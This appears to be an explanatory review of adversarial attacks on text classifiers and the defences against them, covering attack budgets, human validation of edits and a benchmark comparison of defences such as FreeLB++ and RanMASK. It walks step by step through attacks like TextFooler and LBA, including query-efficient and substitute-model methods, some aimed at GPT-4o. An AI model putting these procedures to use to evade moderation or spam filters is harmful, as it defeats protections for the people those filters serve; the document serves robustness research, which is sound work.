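# How well defences for text classifiers hold up as attacks and data change

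## What does it mean to attack and to defend a text classifier?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one class from a fixed list. Spam filters are the most familiar example, and other classifiers sort news by topic, judge whether a film review is favourable, or flag abusive comments for a moderator. Small, deliberate edits can make a classifier mislabel a text that any reader would still classify correctly. Researchers have published many methods for finding these edits, and many defences against them. A defence that looks strong against one attack, at one strength, on one dataset, can look weak when any of the three changes.

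### From words to class probabilities

Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks. The network turns each word, or fragment of a word, into an embedding (the vector of numbers by which the model represents it) and passes these vectors through many layers of arithmetic. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, which can take any value. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into class probabilities:

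$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities sum to 1, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, for example, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The probability of the predicted class is the classifier's stated confidence. Commercial services often return these probabilities to anyone who submits a text. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) describes a sentiment service that returns separate values for "positive", "neutral" and "negative".

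Researchers in this field most often test BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learned general language patterns by filling in masked words, and its users then train it further on labelled examples for their own task. Many studies use AG News, a dataset of short news items on four topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology), and IMDB, a dataset of much longer film reviews labelled positive or negative.

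### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a text that someone has edited so that the classifier errs although the correct label has not changed. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, write the condition for a classifier $f$, an original text $x$ with correct label $y$, and an edited text $x'$ as

$$f(x') \neq y, \qquad \mathrm{Sim}(x, x') \geq \varepsilon_{\min}$$

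where $\mathrm{Sim}$ is an automatic score of how close the two texts are in meaning and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the lowest score the tester accepts.

Replacing one word can be enough to change a classifier's label. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) describe an AG News item that began "seoul allies calm on nuclear shock". Their classifier labelled it science and technology with 74% confidence, but after they replaced "nuclear" with "atomic", it chose world news with 87% confidence. In another of their examples, replacing "funny" with "laughable" flips a film review from positive to negative. This example is less clean because a reader might well find "laughable" ruder. The similarity score is only a stand-in for the real requirement, which is that people would still give the text the same label.

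These attacks target a trained classifier while it is in use. Poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data, is a different threat.

Attacks on text work differently from attacks on images. An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to see, and can use calculus to find the direction of each change. Words can't be changed this gradually, because there is no word a thousandth of the way from "nuclear" to "atomic". Attackers on text therefore mostly search by trying a replacement, checking the classifier's output, and keeping or discarding the replacement accordingly.

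### A greedy attack, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the best-known attack of this kind. A threat model states what the attacker knows, may change and wants. In TextFooler's threat model, the attacker knows nothing about the classifier's design, parameters or training data, but can submit texts and read the prediction and confidence scores. Each submission is a query. For a text $X$ with correct label $Y$, the attack runs as follows.

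1. Rank the words. The attacker deletes each word $w_i$ in turn, submits what remains, and records how far the probability of the correct class falls: $I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$. If the deletion alone tips the prediction to another class, the attacker adds the rise in that other class's probability to the score. Words such as "the" and "when" then drop off the list, because replacing them would wreck the grammar.
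2. List replacements. For the highest-ranked word, the attacker collects up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in a table of word embeddings, ignoring any whose cosine similarity to the original is below 0.7. This list is the word's synonym set. The table is a special one that its makers adjusted to bring synonyms together, because ordinary embeddings can place "better" right next to "worst".
3. Filter them. Candidates must be the same part of speech as the original word. The attacker then puts each survivor into the sentence and compares the result with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one vector. Candidates whose sentences score below a preset threshold drop out.
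4. Query. The attacker submits every remaining version to the classifier.
5. Stop or continue. If any version changes the prediction, the attacker keeps the one closest in meaning to the original, and the attack has succeeded. If none does, the attacker keeps the replacement that lowers the probability of the correct class the most and returns to step 2 with the next word. An attack that reaches the end of the list without a changed prediction has failed.

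Jin and colleagues give the example of a negative review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", which changed the classifier's label from negative to positive.

The attack succeeds mostly because of the ranking in step 1. When Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on AG News and picked the words at random, changing the same share of each text, the classifier still got 80.8% of the texts right. When they used the ranking to pick the words, it got 12.5% right. The ranking depends entirely on the classifier's confidence scores, so a defence that distorts the scores can stop the attack without making the classifier's decisions any sounder.

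The attack is greedy, meaning it settles one word at a time and never revisits a choice. It can therefore miss combinations of edits that would have worked, but it needs relatively few queries. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) reports that TextFooler needed an average of 357 queries per AG News text, compared with 3,495 for an attack that evolves populations of edited texts.

### Four relatives of TextFooler

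Most other attacks in the comparisons follow the same two stages, ranking and then replacing, but they differ in how they rank and what replacements they use.

- DeepWordBug, from Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, misspells the most important words by swapping, substituting, deleting or inserting a letter ("artist" becomes "artsit").
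- TextBugger tries five edits on each important word (a space inside it, a missing letter, two swapped letters, a look-alike character such as 0 for o, or a near-synonym) and keeps whichever lowers the confidence most.
- PWWS, the method of Ren and colleagues, takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet, exchanges names for other names of the same type, and orders the words by combining two drops in probability: the drop when the word is blanked out and the drop that its best replacement achieves.
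- BERT-Attack ranks words by masking each one and measuring the change in the logit, then asks BERT itself for replacements that suit the whole sentence.

Misspelling a word works as an attack because a word-based classifier has a finite dictionary. Any word outside it gets the same "unknown" vector, which is probably nothing like the original word's vector. BERT splits rare words into fragments instead, so a typo becomes a series of odd fragments. BERT-Attack chooses replacement words with a model that fills gaps, which can produce antonyms as easily as synonyms, so Li and colleagues had to filter out antonyms when they attacked sentiment classifiers.

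These attacks date from 2018 to 2020 and are still in regular use. *WADBERT* (2026), for example, tests its classifier for malicious web requests with TextFooler and BERT-Attack, among others. Researchers keep using these attacks partly out of habit and partly because of the software available. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, point out that TextAttack, the library most researchers rely on, includes only attacks from before 2021.

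### What the attacker can see

The same attacker can be far more or less dangerous depending on access, and the literature distinguishes three levels.

An attacker with white-box access has the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each part of the input changes. The attacker can then rank words by their effect on the output without deleting each one to test it, as the white-box version of TextBugger does. In the *WADBERT* tests, the one attack that ranked words by gradient had a higher success rate on both datasets than any of the four attacks without white-box access.

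A score-based attacker sees only the class probabilities or logits. TextFooler and its four relatives are score-based in their usual form. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) call this "soft-label" access in *OASIS*. Many older papers call it "black-box", a term that also covers the more restrictive case below.

A hard-label attacker sees only the predicted class. Step 1 of TextFooler then fails, because deleting one word seldom changes the label and there is no score to compare. *TextDecepter* (2020) argues that this setting still matters because an operator who wants to discourage easy attacks can hide the scores. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes an attack that works without scores. It starts from a heavily altered text that the classifier already gets wrong, moves it back towards the original for as long as the label stays wrong, and then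 searches for the version closest in meaning to the original. Different hard-label attacks succeed on different texts, so Chen and colleagues run several in sequence, starting again from the original text each time one fails.

### Families of defence

*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) sorts defences into three main groups, and *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) sorts them into four. Sorting them by mechanism is more useful for judging how well they will hold up, because the mechanism determines what the defender must know about the attack in advance.

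In **augmentation with attacked texts**, the defender runs an attack on the training texts, gives the edited versions their original labels, and trains the classifier on both. This helped a little when Jin and colleagues tried it with BERT on a set of short film reviews. The share of texts that BERT still classified correctly under the TextFooler attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%, and the attacker had to change 21.0% of the words instead of 16.7%. The number of possible edits grows exponentially with the length of the text, so the added examples cover only a small fraction of them, and they come only from the attack the defender chose. A variant named MixADA also trains on blends of examples to widen the coverage.

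**Adversarial training in embedding space.** Here the defender skips the search for words and shifts the embeddings directly. The objective is a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\, y\big) \right]$$

In this formula, $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the classifier $f_\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}$ for the average over texts $x$ and correct labels $y$ from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. $X$ is the matrix of embeddings of the words in $x$, and $\delta$ is a shift added to it, whose size $\|\delta\|$ can be at most $\epsilon$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximum finds the shift that raises the loss most for each training text, and the outer minimum adjusts the parameters to make the average of these worst-case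 losses as small as possible.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so the training procedure approximates it in steps. Each step moves $\delta$ a distance $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and if $\delta$ has then left the ball of radius $\epsilon$, the procedure projects it back to the edge. This is called projected gradient descent (PGD), and FreeLB, TA-VAT and InfoBERT build on the same idea. In their 2021 benchmark, Li and colleagues also tried leaving out the projection, and named the result FreeLB++. The number of steps then limits the shift in place of $\epsilon$, because $t$ steps of length $\alpha$ move $\delta$ a distance of at most about $t\alpha$.

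This family needs neither a particular attack nor a list of synonyms. But the worst shift usually leads to a point in the embedding space that corresponds to no word, and Wang and Lin report that many researchers blame this for the family's limited success.

**Training within regions of synonyms.** Two methods, DNE and ASCC, make the shift in a word's embedding more meaningful by confining it to a region defined by the word's synonyms. They train the classifier on points in the convex hull of the embeddings of the word and its synonyms, which is the set of all weighted averages of these vectors with non-negative weights that sum to 1. If the synonyms of "film" were "movie" and "picture", the hull would be the triangle with the three words' embeddings as its corners. Both methods need synonym sets drawn up beforehand, and an attacker can use a different thesaurus.

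A related method, interval bound propagation, goes further by providing a certified defence, one with a proof that no edit within a stated limit changes the prediction. It computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values that any combination of the listed synonyms could produce. If the correct class still scores highest in the worst case, no substitution from the list can change the prediction. The calculation depends on the network's architecture, so it cannot always be applied unchanged to another model.

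In **randomised smoothing**, the classifier labels many randomly altered copies of the text, and the defender combines the results. SAFER replaces words at random with synonyms, while RanMASK masks words at random, so a word chosen by the attacker survives in only some of the copies. Statistical arguments about the whole collection of copies can again provide a certificate. SAFER's certificate holds only if the defender knows the attacker's synonym set, an assumption RanMASK's doesn't need. The defender can combine the results by averaging logits or by counting votes, and this choice changes what a score-based attacker can see. Li and colleagues averaged logits in their main comparison, over 100 copies of each AG News text and 16 of each IMDB review.

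**Confidence regularisation** changes the training so that the classifier becomes less sure of its predictions, and it needs no synonyms or attacked texts. Label smoothing softens the training targets, for instance from 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05. Flooding-X keeps the training loss from falling below a set level. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax during training. With $T = 10$, the value Wang and Lin used, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 0.88 and 0.12. Wang and Lin call this method TTSO and add a variant, TTSO++, in which the temperature varies with how uncertain the prediction is. Their description of the variant is a little confusing because they call for a lower temperature when the classifier is uncertain, but their formula raises it.

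The defender can leave the classifier unchanged and rewrite its input instead. A spelling corrector turns "artsit" back into "artist", which counters much of DeepWordBug, but it leaves correctly spelled synonyms unchanged. Other methods replace words with synonyms in the hope of undoing the attacker's choice, but the defender seldom knows which replacements the attacker considered. Newer methods, such as MaskPure and DiffuseDef, corrupt the input with masks or noise and then have a model refill or denoise it. According to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), nobody has yet published an attack designed with knowledge of these denoising defences, so the most important test of their reported gains is still missing.

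An adversarial detector is a separate test that flags texts as probably manipulated. It does not recover the right label, so someone still has to decide what to do with a flagged text, and a false alarm can cause harm too. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes an attack that exploits this. The attacker edits a text so that the detector raises an alarm while the classifier still gives the correct answer, and the people in charge come to distrust both.

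### Four measures and how they fit together

Papers on defences nearly always report the same four figures.

- Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test texts that the classifier labels correctly.
- Accuracy under attack is the share of test texts that it still labels correctly after an attacker has tried to change each one.
- Attack success rate is the share of attempted texts, normally those the classifier first got right, on which the attack causes an error.
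- Average queries is the mean number of requests that the attacker makes per text. Li and colleagues define it over the attacker's queries in general, whereas Wang and Lin define it as the number needed for a successful attack, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

The first three are tied together. Suppose the classifier gets $C$ out of $N$ texts right and the attacker flips $S$ of those. Clean accuracy is $C/N$, attack success rate is $S/C$, and accuracy under attack is $(C-S)/N$. It follows that

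$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

Li and colleagues report that BERT with no defence has a clean accuracy of 94.5% on AG News, and that TextFooler has an attack success rate of 79.6% against it, at 317 queries per text. The formula gives an accuracy under attack of 0.945 × 0.204, or 19.3%, and they report 19.1%. The two differ slightly because Li and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the full test set but attacked a random sample of 1,000 texts. Their figures imply that BERT classified about 936 of those texts correctly before the attack, and that the attack changed its prediction on about 745 of them, leaving 191 correct.

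The check also shows which denominator they used for the success rate. If it were a share of all 1,000 texts, the accuracy under attack would have been about 15%.

Each of these figures can mislead when read alone. A program that files every article under sports has an attack success rate of zero, since no edit can change its answer. The AG News test set has equal numbers of texts in its four classes, so this program would score 25% both on clean texts and under attack. Its accuracy under attack would be higher than undefended BERT's 19.1%, and only its low clean accuracy would show that it is useless.

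The figures also depend on how the test is set up. Jin and colleagues also ran TextFooler against BERT on AG News, and accuracy fell to 12.5%, compared with 19.1% in the test by Li and colleagues. Jin and colleagues didn't limit the share of words the attacker could change, while Li and colleagues capped it at 30%. That probably explains part of the difference, although each group also trained its own copy of BERT and drew its own sample of texts.

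## How is the strength of an attack on text measured?

Researchers usually measure the strength of an attack on an image classifier with a single number, such as the largest change allowed to any pixel. Text has no equivalent measure, and even a one-word edit can change the correct label. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Elephant in the Room* that adding "not" to a sentence or replacing "good" with "tolerable" can reverse its sentiment.

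*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) proposes four kinds of constraint for attacks on text. The edited text may have to keep its meaning, stay grammatical, keep most of the original characters, or avoid looking tampered with. Which constraints matter depends on the attacker's aim. A phishing email has to look genuine to its reader, but people who download a pirated document may know it was altered and not mind.

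An attack budget is therefore a bundle of limits, and comparing two attacks on one of them says little unless the others match.

### The limits one by one

The most common limit is on the share of words changed. For a text of $L$ words $w_1, \dots, w_L$ and an edited version $w'_1, \dots, w'_L$, Li and colleagues define it as

$$\rho = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbb{I}\{w_i \neq w'_i\}$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the words at position $i$ differ and 0 if they match. The formula works only for attacks that replace words one for one, since an inserted word would shift every later position. It also gives a swap of "nuclear" for "atomic" the same weight as a swap of "good" for "bad".

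Edit distance suits attacks that misspell words. The usual version, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. A limit of two edits would allow the typo "artsit" for "artist", which takes two, but rule out the synonym "atomic" for "nuclear", which takes seven. It would also allow "unfunny" for "funny", which takes two edits but reverses the meaning.

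An attacker may consider up to $K$ synonyms as replacements for each word. The number of possible edited texts grows very fast with $K$. An attacker who changes 13 words of a 44-word text, with 50 candidates for each, can choose among roughly $6 \times 10^{32}$ edited texts. A larger $K$ also lowers the quality of the edits, because the 50th-nearest neighbour of a word in an embedding table may not be a synonym.

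Testers set a minimum semantic similarity to catch such bad replacements. An encoder turns the original and the edited text into vectors $u$ and $v$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{Sim} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A score of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. Scores depend on the encoder, so a threshold of 0.84 may be stricter with one encoder than with another. Encoders also only approximate human judgement. On a standard set of human similarity ratings, Morris and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.78 for the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, and 0.87 for a version of BERT trained to measure similarity.

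The remaining limits are on the attacker's effort. A query cap limits how many times the attacker can query the classifier for each text. Computing power matters most to attackers who can run their search on a copy of the classifier or a substitute for it.

### Where Li and colleagues set the limits

Li and colleagues needed the same attack budget for every defence in their 2021 benchmark. To choose it, they ran five attacks (TextFooler, TextBugger, BERT-Attack, PWWS and DeepWordBug) on an undefended BERT, raising one limit at a time while holding the others fixed. On AG News, with the share of words capped at 30%, accuracy under attack fell as the synonym limit $K$ rose, but it hardly fell further beyond about 50, so they set $K$ at 50. The same procedure gave a 30% cap on words for AG News, and limits of 50 synonyms and 10% of words for IMDB.

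For the other two limits, they took the minimum similarity of 0.84 from earlier work and derived the query cap from how a greedy attack operates. Such an attack replaces each word at most once and tries at most $K$ candidates for it, so a cap of $K \times L$ queries for a text of $L$ words lets it try almost every candidate. The budgets for texts of average length are as follows.

| | AG News | IMDB |
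|---|---|---|
| Average length | 44 words | 208 words |
| Words the attacker may change | 30%, about 13 | 10%, about 20 |
| Synonyms per word | 50 | 50 |
| Minimum similarity | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Queries | 50 × 44 = 2,200 | 50 × 208 = 10,400 |

The smaller percentage on IMDB still lets the attacker change more words. The query cap on each dataset is well above what TextFooler used on average against undefended BERT, which was about a seventh of the cap on AG News and a twentieth on IMDB, or 488 queries per review.

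Setting limits where the curve levels off has two weaknesses. Extra freedom stops helping the attacker at that point, but the altered texts may no longer mean what they did before. Li and colleagues also drew their curves for a BERT with no defence, and an attacker facing a strong defence might still gain from a 60th synonym.

### When the edit changes the right answer

The attack TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", from a favourable film review, to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changed from positive to negative, so the attack counted as a success. But a human reader would probably also label the new text negative. If the correct label has changed, the text isn't an adversarial example and doesn't reveal a fault in the classifier, and a defence that kept the old label would be wrong.

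Morris and colleagues, who report this example, tested how common the problem is in TextFooler and an older attack that uses a genetic algorithm. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 texts from successful attacks. Ten people rated whether the changes to each text preserved its original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues required an average of at least 4, but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. Earlier studies that asked about similarity probably got higher ratings, because people tend to call two sentences "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ.

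Morris and colleagues then looked for thresholds that people would accept. They raised the minimum cosine similarity to 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between whole texts, and added a grammar checker. The 0.98 is measured with a BERT-based encoder, so it isn't comparable with the 0.84 that Li and colleagues used. The average rating for meaning rose to about 4, and people found the edits harder to spot. TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews of businesses. The word-level threshold caused most of the drop. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the other changes, the success rate on IMDB rose to 87.1%.

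On this evidence, BERT is fairly robust to synonyms, and most of its apparent weakness comes from loose limits on the edits an attack can make. But Morris and colleagues asked readers whether the edits preserved meaning, while a classifier only has to get the class right. An edit can change the meaning of a negative review without making it positive. Studies that asked readers for the label found less of a problem with the edits, at least for TextFooler.

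In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had 43 crowdworkers attack a sentiment classifier by replacing single words in IMDB reviews. The workers saw the classifier's response after each change. The researchers also ran four automatic attacks on the same 170 reviews: TextFooler, the genetic attack, BAE and SememePSO. BAE gets its replacement words from BERT, much as BERT-Attack does, and SememePSO searches with a swarm of candidate texts. Other people then rated the sentiment of the altered reviews. Among the reviews that had fooled the classifier, the share that kept their original sentiment was 93% for TextFooler, 86% for the genetic attack, 82% for both BAE and SememePSO, and only 58% for the human attackers. The human attackers needed just 10.9 queries on average, though, while some of the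 algorithms needed thousands.

Multiplying this share by the success rate gives the valid success rate, which is how often an attack really worked. TextFooler fooled the classifier on 99.4% of the reviews, so its valid success rate was 0.994 × 0.93, or 92%. The human attackers fooled it on 48.8%, and their valid success rate was 28%.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a much larger study, in which 378 participants judged over 3,000 short texts from three sentiment datasets, including texts edited by nine attacks. Participants gave the correct label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the edited texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues treat the remaining 28% of edited texts as the share of attacks that changed how people understood the text. That is too high, because participants also disagreed with the official label on 11% of the originals,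 so the edits account for only about 17 percentage points.

The average also hides large differences between attacks. Participants correctly labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, which is statistically no different from their rate on the originals, but only 71.1% of BERT-Attack's and 55.4% of BAE's. Random guessing between two classes would give 50%. BAE did far better in the study by Mozes and colleagues, perhaps because one badly chosen word does less harm in a long review than in a text of at most 50 words.

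Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words changed and whether people gave the correct label, though texts with more changes looked more suspicious and their meaning was less clear. So capping changes at 10% or 30% of words doesn't by itself preserve the correct label. The quality of the replacements matters more, since a single antonym can change the correct label.

Xu and colleagues measured an attack's strength by how far it lowered the classifier's accuracy. As HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose its replacements, lowered accuracy on short Yelp reviews to 92.5%, 80.3% and then 75.3%, the similarity between original and edited texts fell from 0.67 to 0.48 to 0.38. TextFooler's texts stayed closer to the originals, with similarity falling from 0.89 to 0.84 as accuracy fell from 86.5% to 73.6%. Xu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers for the sentiment of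 50 texts per attack and strength, and concluded that attacks in general succeed by changing the real sentiment. But for both TextFooler and HotFlip, the crowdworkers agreed with the original label more often at the higher strength, though with 50 texts per group this could be chance.

Human raters are slow and cost money, so newer papers also use a language model to label the texts. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, label the edited texts that had fooled BERT in their attack. GPT-4o gave the original label to 91.9% of the edited IMDB reviews, close to its 93.3% on unedited ones. On MR, a set of film reviews about 20 words long, the figure was only 66.2%, compared with 91.5% for unedited texts. Ten volunteers who labelled 50 edited texts from each dataset got similar results, 90.6% and 70.4%, although their texts came from a run of the attack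 with more queries.

That agreement is encouraging, but GPT-4o is also a classifier, and the same kinds of edits can fool it. Guo and colleagues' attack succeeded on 71.7% of MR texts when they aimed it at GPT-4o itself. If an edit fools both BERT and GPT-4o, the check records a change of meaning even if every human reader would still give the text its original label.

### How many queries does an attack need?

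The attack that Guo and colleagues were checking, also named LBA, is a hard-label attack for small query budgets. They argue that real attackers have to pay for queries and can be detected if they send many near-identical texts. They based their budgets on the average number of queries TextFooler needs, and allowed 100, 200 or 300 per text for AG News and 400, 700 or 1,000 for IMDB. The largest budgets are about a seventh of the cap that Li and colleagues set for AG News and a tenth of their cap for IMDB.

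Like earlier hard-label attacks, LBA replaces random words with synonyms until the label changes and then puts some of the original words back. It then repeats four steps to improve the result.

1. Pick one of the altered positions at random and propose another synonym for it.
2. Score the proposed text $x'$ without consulting the classifier. The score $\pi(x')$ multiplies two estimates: how strongly past label changes point to that position, and how good the text is in similarity, number of changes, grammar and fluency.
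3. Compare it with the current text $x^*$ by computing an acceptance rate,

$$\alpha = \min\left(1, \frac{\pi(x')\, g(x^* \mid x')}{\pi(x^*)\, g(x' \mid x^*)}\right)$$

where $g(a \mid b)$ is the weight given to a move from text $b$ to text $a$. If $\alpha$ doesn't exceed a random number, discard the proposal. Poor proposals therefore mostly cost no queries.

4. Submit a proposal that survives. If the classifier still gets it wrong, restore any original words that can go back without correcting the label.

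A greedy attack processes each word once, whereas LBA can revisit the same position any number of times. The results against BERT on AG News were as follows.

| Queries allowed | Success rate of all hard-label attacks | Words changed by LBA | Words changed by the next-best hard-label attack | Success rate of TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78.0% | 14.3% | 25.4% | 16.1% |
| 200 | 86.0% | 13.7% | 18.1% | 36.2% |
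| 300 | 87.7% | 12.7% | 14.9% | 55.9% |

All the hard-label attacks begin with the same random start, so they have the same success rate. LBA changes fewer words than the others, but most of that advantage is gone by 300 queries. TextFooler does worse than all of them even though it uses the class probabilities. It takes about 43 queries to rank the words of an average AG News text before it tries any replacement, while the random start changes as many words as necessary. At 100 queries, three of the four rival attacks changed more than 30% of the words on average, so many of their texts would exceed the limit that Li and colleagues set. A success rate at 100 queries is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many words the attacker could change.

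The attack in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) needs even fewer queries. The attacker first submits 50 texts to the target and records the labels, then sorts these texts into three clusters and trains a substitute model to predict the cluster. The attacker works out the edits on this substitute and sends only the finished text to the target. With one query per text, the attack changed the labels GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave to an average of 45.5% of tweets in a dataset of emotions and 41.4% of film reviews in a dataset with five grades of sentiment. With five attempts per text, the average was 69.4% on both datasets. The count of one query excludes the 50 preparatory queries and all the computing on the substitute. The definition of success is also lenient, because any change of label counts, even from "very positive" to "positive".

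Other attacks can lower accuracy further by changing more words and making more queries. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) describes GAversary, a genetic attack that keeps a population of edited texts, combines pairs of the better ones and adds new replacements in each generation. On MR it cut the accuracy of a small neural network from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE cut it to 27.6%. GAversary changed 21.4% of the words and used 92 queries per text, compared with 12.9% and 59 for BAE. It was much weaker against BERT on AG News, where accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 73.2%. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy to 19.1%, using more queries and changing up to 30% of the words. Singh and colleagues set no minimum similarity and did not have anyone check the labels, so it is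 unclear how many of GAversary's extra successes are valid.

Morris and colleagues separated the effect of a better search from the effect of looser limits by running a greedy and a genetic search on MR under identical limits. With TextFooler's limits, the genetic search raised the attack's success rate from 91.1% to 95.0%, but needed 3,226 queries per text instead of 77. With their own stricter limits on meaning and grammar, it raised the rate from 10.6% to 12.0%. The genetic search added at most four percentage points to the success rate, while the stricter limits lowered it by about 80.

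### Should a test limit queries at all?

In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) defend classifiers by having a language model rewrite each input, and they tested this defence with no limit on the attacker's queries. They note that the field has no established protocol and that a lower query limit makes a defence look better, so they chose the hardest conditions. Singh and colleagues add that extra queries matter less when the owner of a model is testing it offline, and that a system used in finance, law or medicine may justify the most thorough search available.

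Li and colleagues think a test without a cap on queries is unfair to defenders, because almost no model stays accurate against an attacker who can make a massive number of them. They also had practical reasons. They tried two attacks that evolve populations of texts, but left them out of the benchmark because they ran very slowly and did poorly under the cap. Guo and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues, argue that limits are realistic because attackers have finite resources, risk detection and often see only labels.

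The disagreement is smaller in practice than it sounds, because Gupta and colleagues used five greedy attacks, including TextFooler, and a greedy attack stops when it runs out of words to change. That takes at most roughly $K \times L$ queries, the figure Li and colleagues used to set their cap. The choice matters much more for genetic and sampling attacks, which can continue for as long as the tester allows.

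The choice of query cap also depends on what the tester wants to know. Without a cap, the tester can search for any harmful edit that the other limits allow. A test with a realistic cap estimates whether an outsider would find one before running out of money or having their account blocked. A defence that only makes harmful edits harder to find will do well in the capped test and badly in the uncapped one. Such a defence may still be useful to an operator who watches for suspicious traffic, but it is much less useful against attackers who search on a substitute model, as Wang and colleagues did, and submit only the finished text.

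## Which defences do best when all face the same attacks?

Before 2021, papers on new defences set very different limits on the attacker, and most tried only a few attacks. A defence with 50% accuracy under attack might have been better than one with 40%, or it might just have faced a weaker attacker. Li and colleagues built their benchmark to remove this doubt. They compared ten existing defences and a new one, FreeLB++, each protecting a copy of BERT against TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack. The attackers all had the same four limits, and each attack tried to change 1,000 texts from AG News and 1,000 from IMDB.

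No defence had access to the attackers' synonym lists, but augmentation with attacked texts still had one advantage, because the defender has to know an attack beforehand to produce the training examples.

### Changes of rank in the 2021 benchmark

The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under two of the three attacks, in per cent.

| Defence | Type | AG News: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDB: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
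|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Augmentation | attacked texts | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| MixADA | attacked texts, blended | 94.3 | 37.5 | 39.1 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.6 |
| PGD | embedding shifts | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | embedding shifts | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| TA-VAT | embedding shifts | 94.8 | 31.0 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 19.2 |
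| InfoBERT | embedding shifts | 95.1 | 31.8 | 42.4 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 11.3 |
| DNE | synonym regions | 93.9 | 28.7 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | synonym regions | 92.3 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | random synonyms | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | random masks | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | embedding shifts | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

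FreeLB++ also led under TextBugger, with 55.9% on AG News and 42.9% on IMDB, so it came first in five of the six combinations of attack and dataset. The exception was BERT-Attack on AG News, where it came seventh of eleven and RanMASK led by several points. FreeLB++ lost no clean accuracy, while RanMASK lost 2.8 points on AG News and ASCC lost 4.3 on IMDB.

The order below first place depends heavily on the test. Augmentation was second on AG News under TextFooler but joint last on IMDB, and under BERT-Attack on IMDB it was barely better than no defence. SAFER did better on IMDB, where it was second under all three attacks, than on AG News, where it was ninth under BERT-Attack.

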